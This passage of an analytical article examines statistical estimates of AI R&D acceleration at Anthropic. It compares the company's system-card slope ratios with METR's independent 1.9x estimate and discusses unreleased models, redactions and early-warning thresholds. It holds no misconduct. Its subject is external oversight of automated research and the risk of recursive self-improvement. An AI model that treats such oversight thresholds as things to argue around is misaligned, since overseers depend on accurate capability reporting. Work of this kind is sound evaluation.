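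Waiting longer will hardly improve the answer, because new models make the later slope more precise but don't reduce the uncertainty in the slope before ChatGPT. This problem is much worse for the ECI, whose earlier slope depends on four records from fourteen weeks. Better estimates for old models would help more than another year of new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one of the models METR examined at Anthropic was called "Unreleased 2022". Its score could help fill the gap in the ECI frontier between March 2022 and March 2023, though one more model would still leave the early slope very uncertain.

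### Anthropic's own slope ratios

To detect a recent acceleration, Anthropic compares how fast its models' scores on AECI, its own version of the ECI, rose before and after a break date. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks published with its release, Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7x, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic reported at least 1.5x in the card for Claude Opus 5.5.

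Anthropic also estimates how much AI speeds up its research. This speed-up differs from the AECI slope because people, computing power and data can also change the rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2 in the public version and gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private one. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

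METR, which read the private version of the report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

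The dispute over 1.97 and 2 raises the same problem as the 1.95x result for April 2024. No estimate from a few recent models is precise enough to show which side of 2 the true value is on. A company that attaches consequences to a fixed threshold therefore has to decide in advance what it will do if the estimate's interval contains it.

### METR's estimate of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. METR staff interviewed employees and had access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before the change and 29 after.

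The interval excludes a constant rate of progress, but it is compatible with both a moderate acceleration and a near-tripling of the rate. It also depends on one set of analytical choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that when METR varied those choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x.

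Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. METR thinks AI assistance is probably responsible for most of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not, but the slopes alone are not enough to identify a cause.

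The ratio depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, the later rate of 29 would be a speed-up of only 1.6x. METR also warns that the index uses tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement.

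Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He added that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

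### Why 1.7x became 1.9x

Anthropic's and METR's figures seem to differ mainly because they cover different models. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Globaia gives the same reason. The Indian Express reports that these models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

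Three models at the end of a series can easily make this much difference. Suppose the earlier rate is 15 points a year, the kink is at the start of October 2025, and Anthropic releases a model every two months for the next year. If all six models lie on a line that rises 25.5 points a year, the speed-up is 1.7x. Adding three unreleased models 9.5, 11 and 12 months after the kink, each about 6 points above the line, raises the fitted rate to 29 points a year and the speed-up to 1.9x. These three have almost as much influence on the later slope as the other six combined because they are far from the kink.

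This is the same frontier-selection problem that affects training compute. Including unreleased models changes the slope, even though the company, the index and the approximate period are the same. Both slopes are valid, since the one for released models shows how fast publicly available AI improves and the one that includes internal models shows how fast the company's abilities improve.

If the later period includes unreleased models, the earlier one should too. Otherwise, the analyst compares the best public models of 2025 with the best internal models of 2026, and growth looks faster than it was because internal models are ahead of public ones. All models should also be dated by the same event. Dating released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training places the newest models too early relative to the rest. At 29 points a year, a two-month difference adds up to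 about 5 points, nearly enough to produce the change in the example.

Including models from all developers instead lowers METR's estimate to 1.4x. Globaia describes two interpretations. If Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, part of its fast progress was catching up, and 1.4x is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, the earlier frontier was overrated and 1.4x is too low. Epoch AI's public frontier, which includes all developers, had shown no further acceleration by September 2026, but it excludes unreleased models.

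### A jump or a change in slope

The released models alone could also fit a single jump in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi was sceptical of this interpretation but considered it valid until METR published the internal scores. The title *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests a jump of roughly 7.5 points, which is six extra months of progress at 15 points a year.

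In the example with six released models, suppose growth stays at 15 points a year but the level jumps by 7.5 points six months after October 2025. Fitting a line with a kink in October then gives a speed-up of 1.6x, close to Anthropic's 1.7x, although the growth rate never changed. If the three later models also stayed on the higher level, adding them would leave the estimate almost unchanged. In METR's analysis, the estimate rose to 1.9x instead, so a single jump at Mythos is no longer a good explanation.

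A second jump is still possible. Globaia cites an analysis published by Scheme in which one larger training run could account for part of the recent rise, with a true speed-up of 1.2x to 1.5x. Only data from later models can distinguish a jump from a lasting change in slope. After a jump, later models would return to the old slope and the estimated speed-up would gradually fall, whereas after a lasting change the estimate would stay near its current value.

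The public index may soon provide another test. In Globaia's copy of the ECI data, Claude Fable 5.2 has a score of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's September trend line for reasoning models would have been at about 168 by then, and earlier records had stayed within about two points of that line. However, Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November, and GPT-4's score is now 122 instead of 126, so part of the gap may come from the new calculation. Even on a consistent scale, one model would not be enough to establish an acceleration. Suppose the rate doubled from 14 points a year, with a scatter of about one point and about seven records a year, as among reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. The delay formula then implies a wait of about three months for a 90% chance of detection with 5% false alarms.
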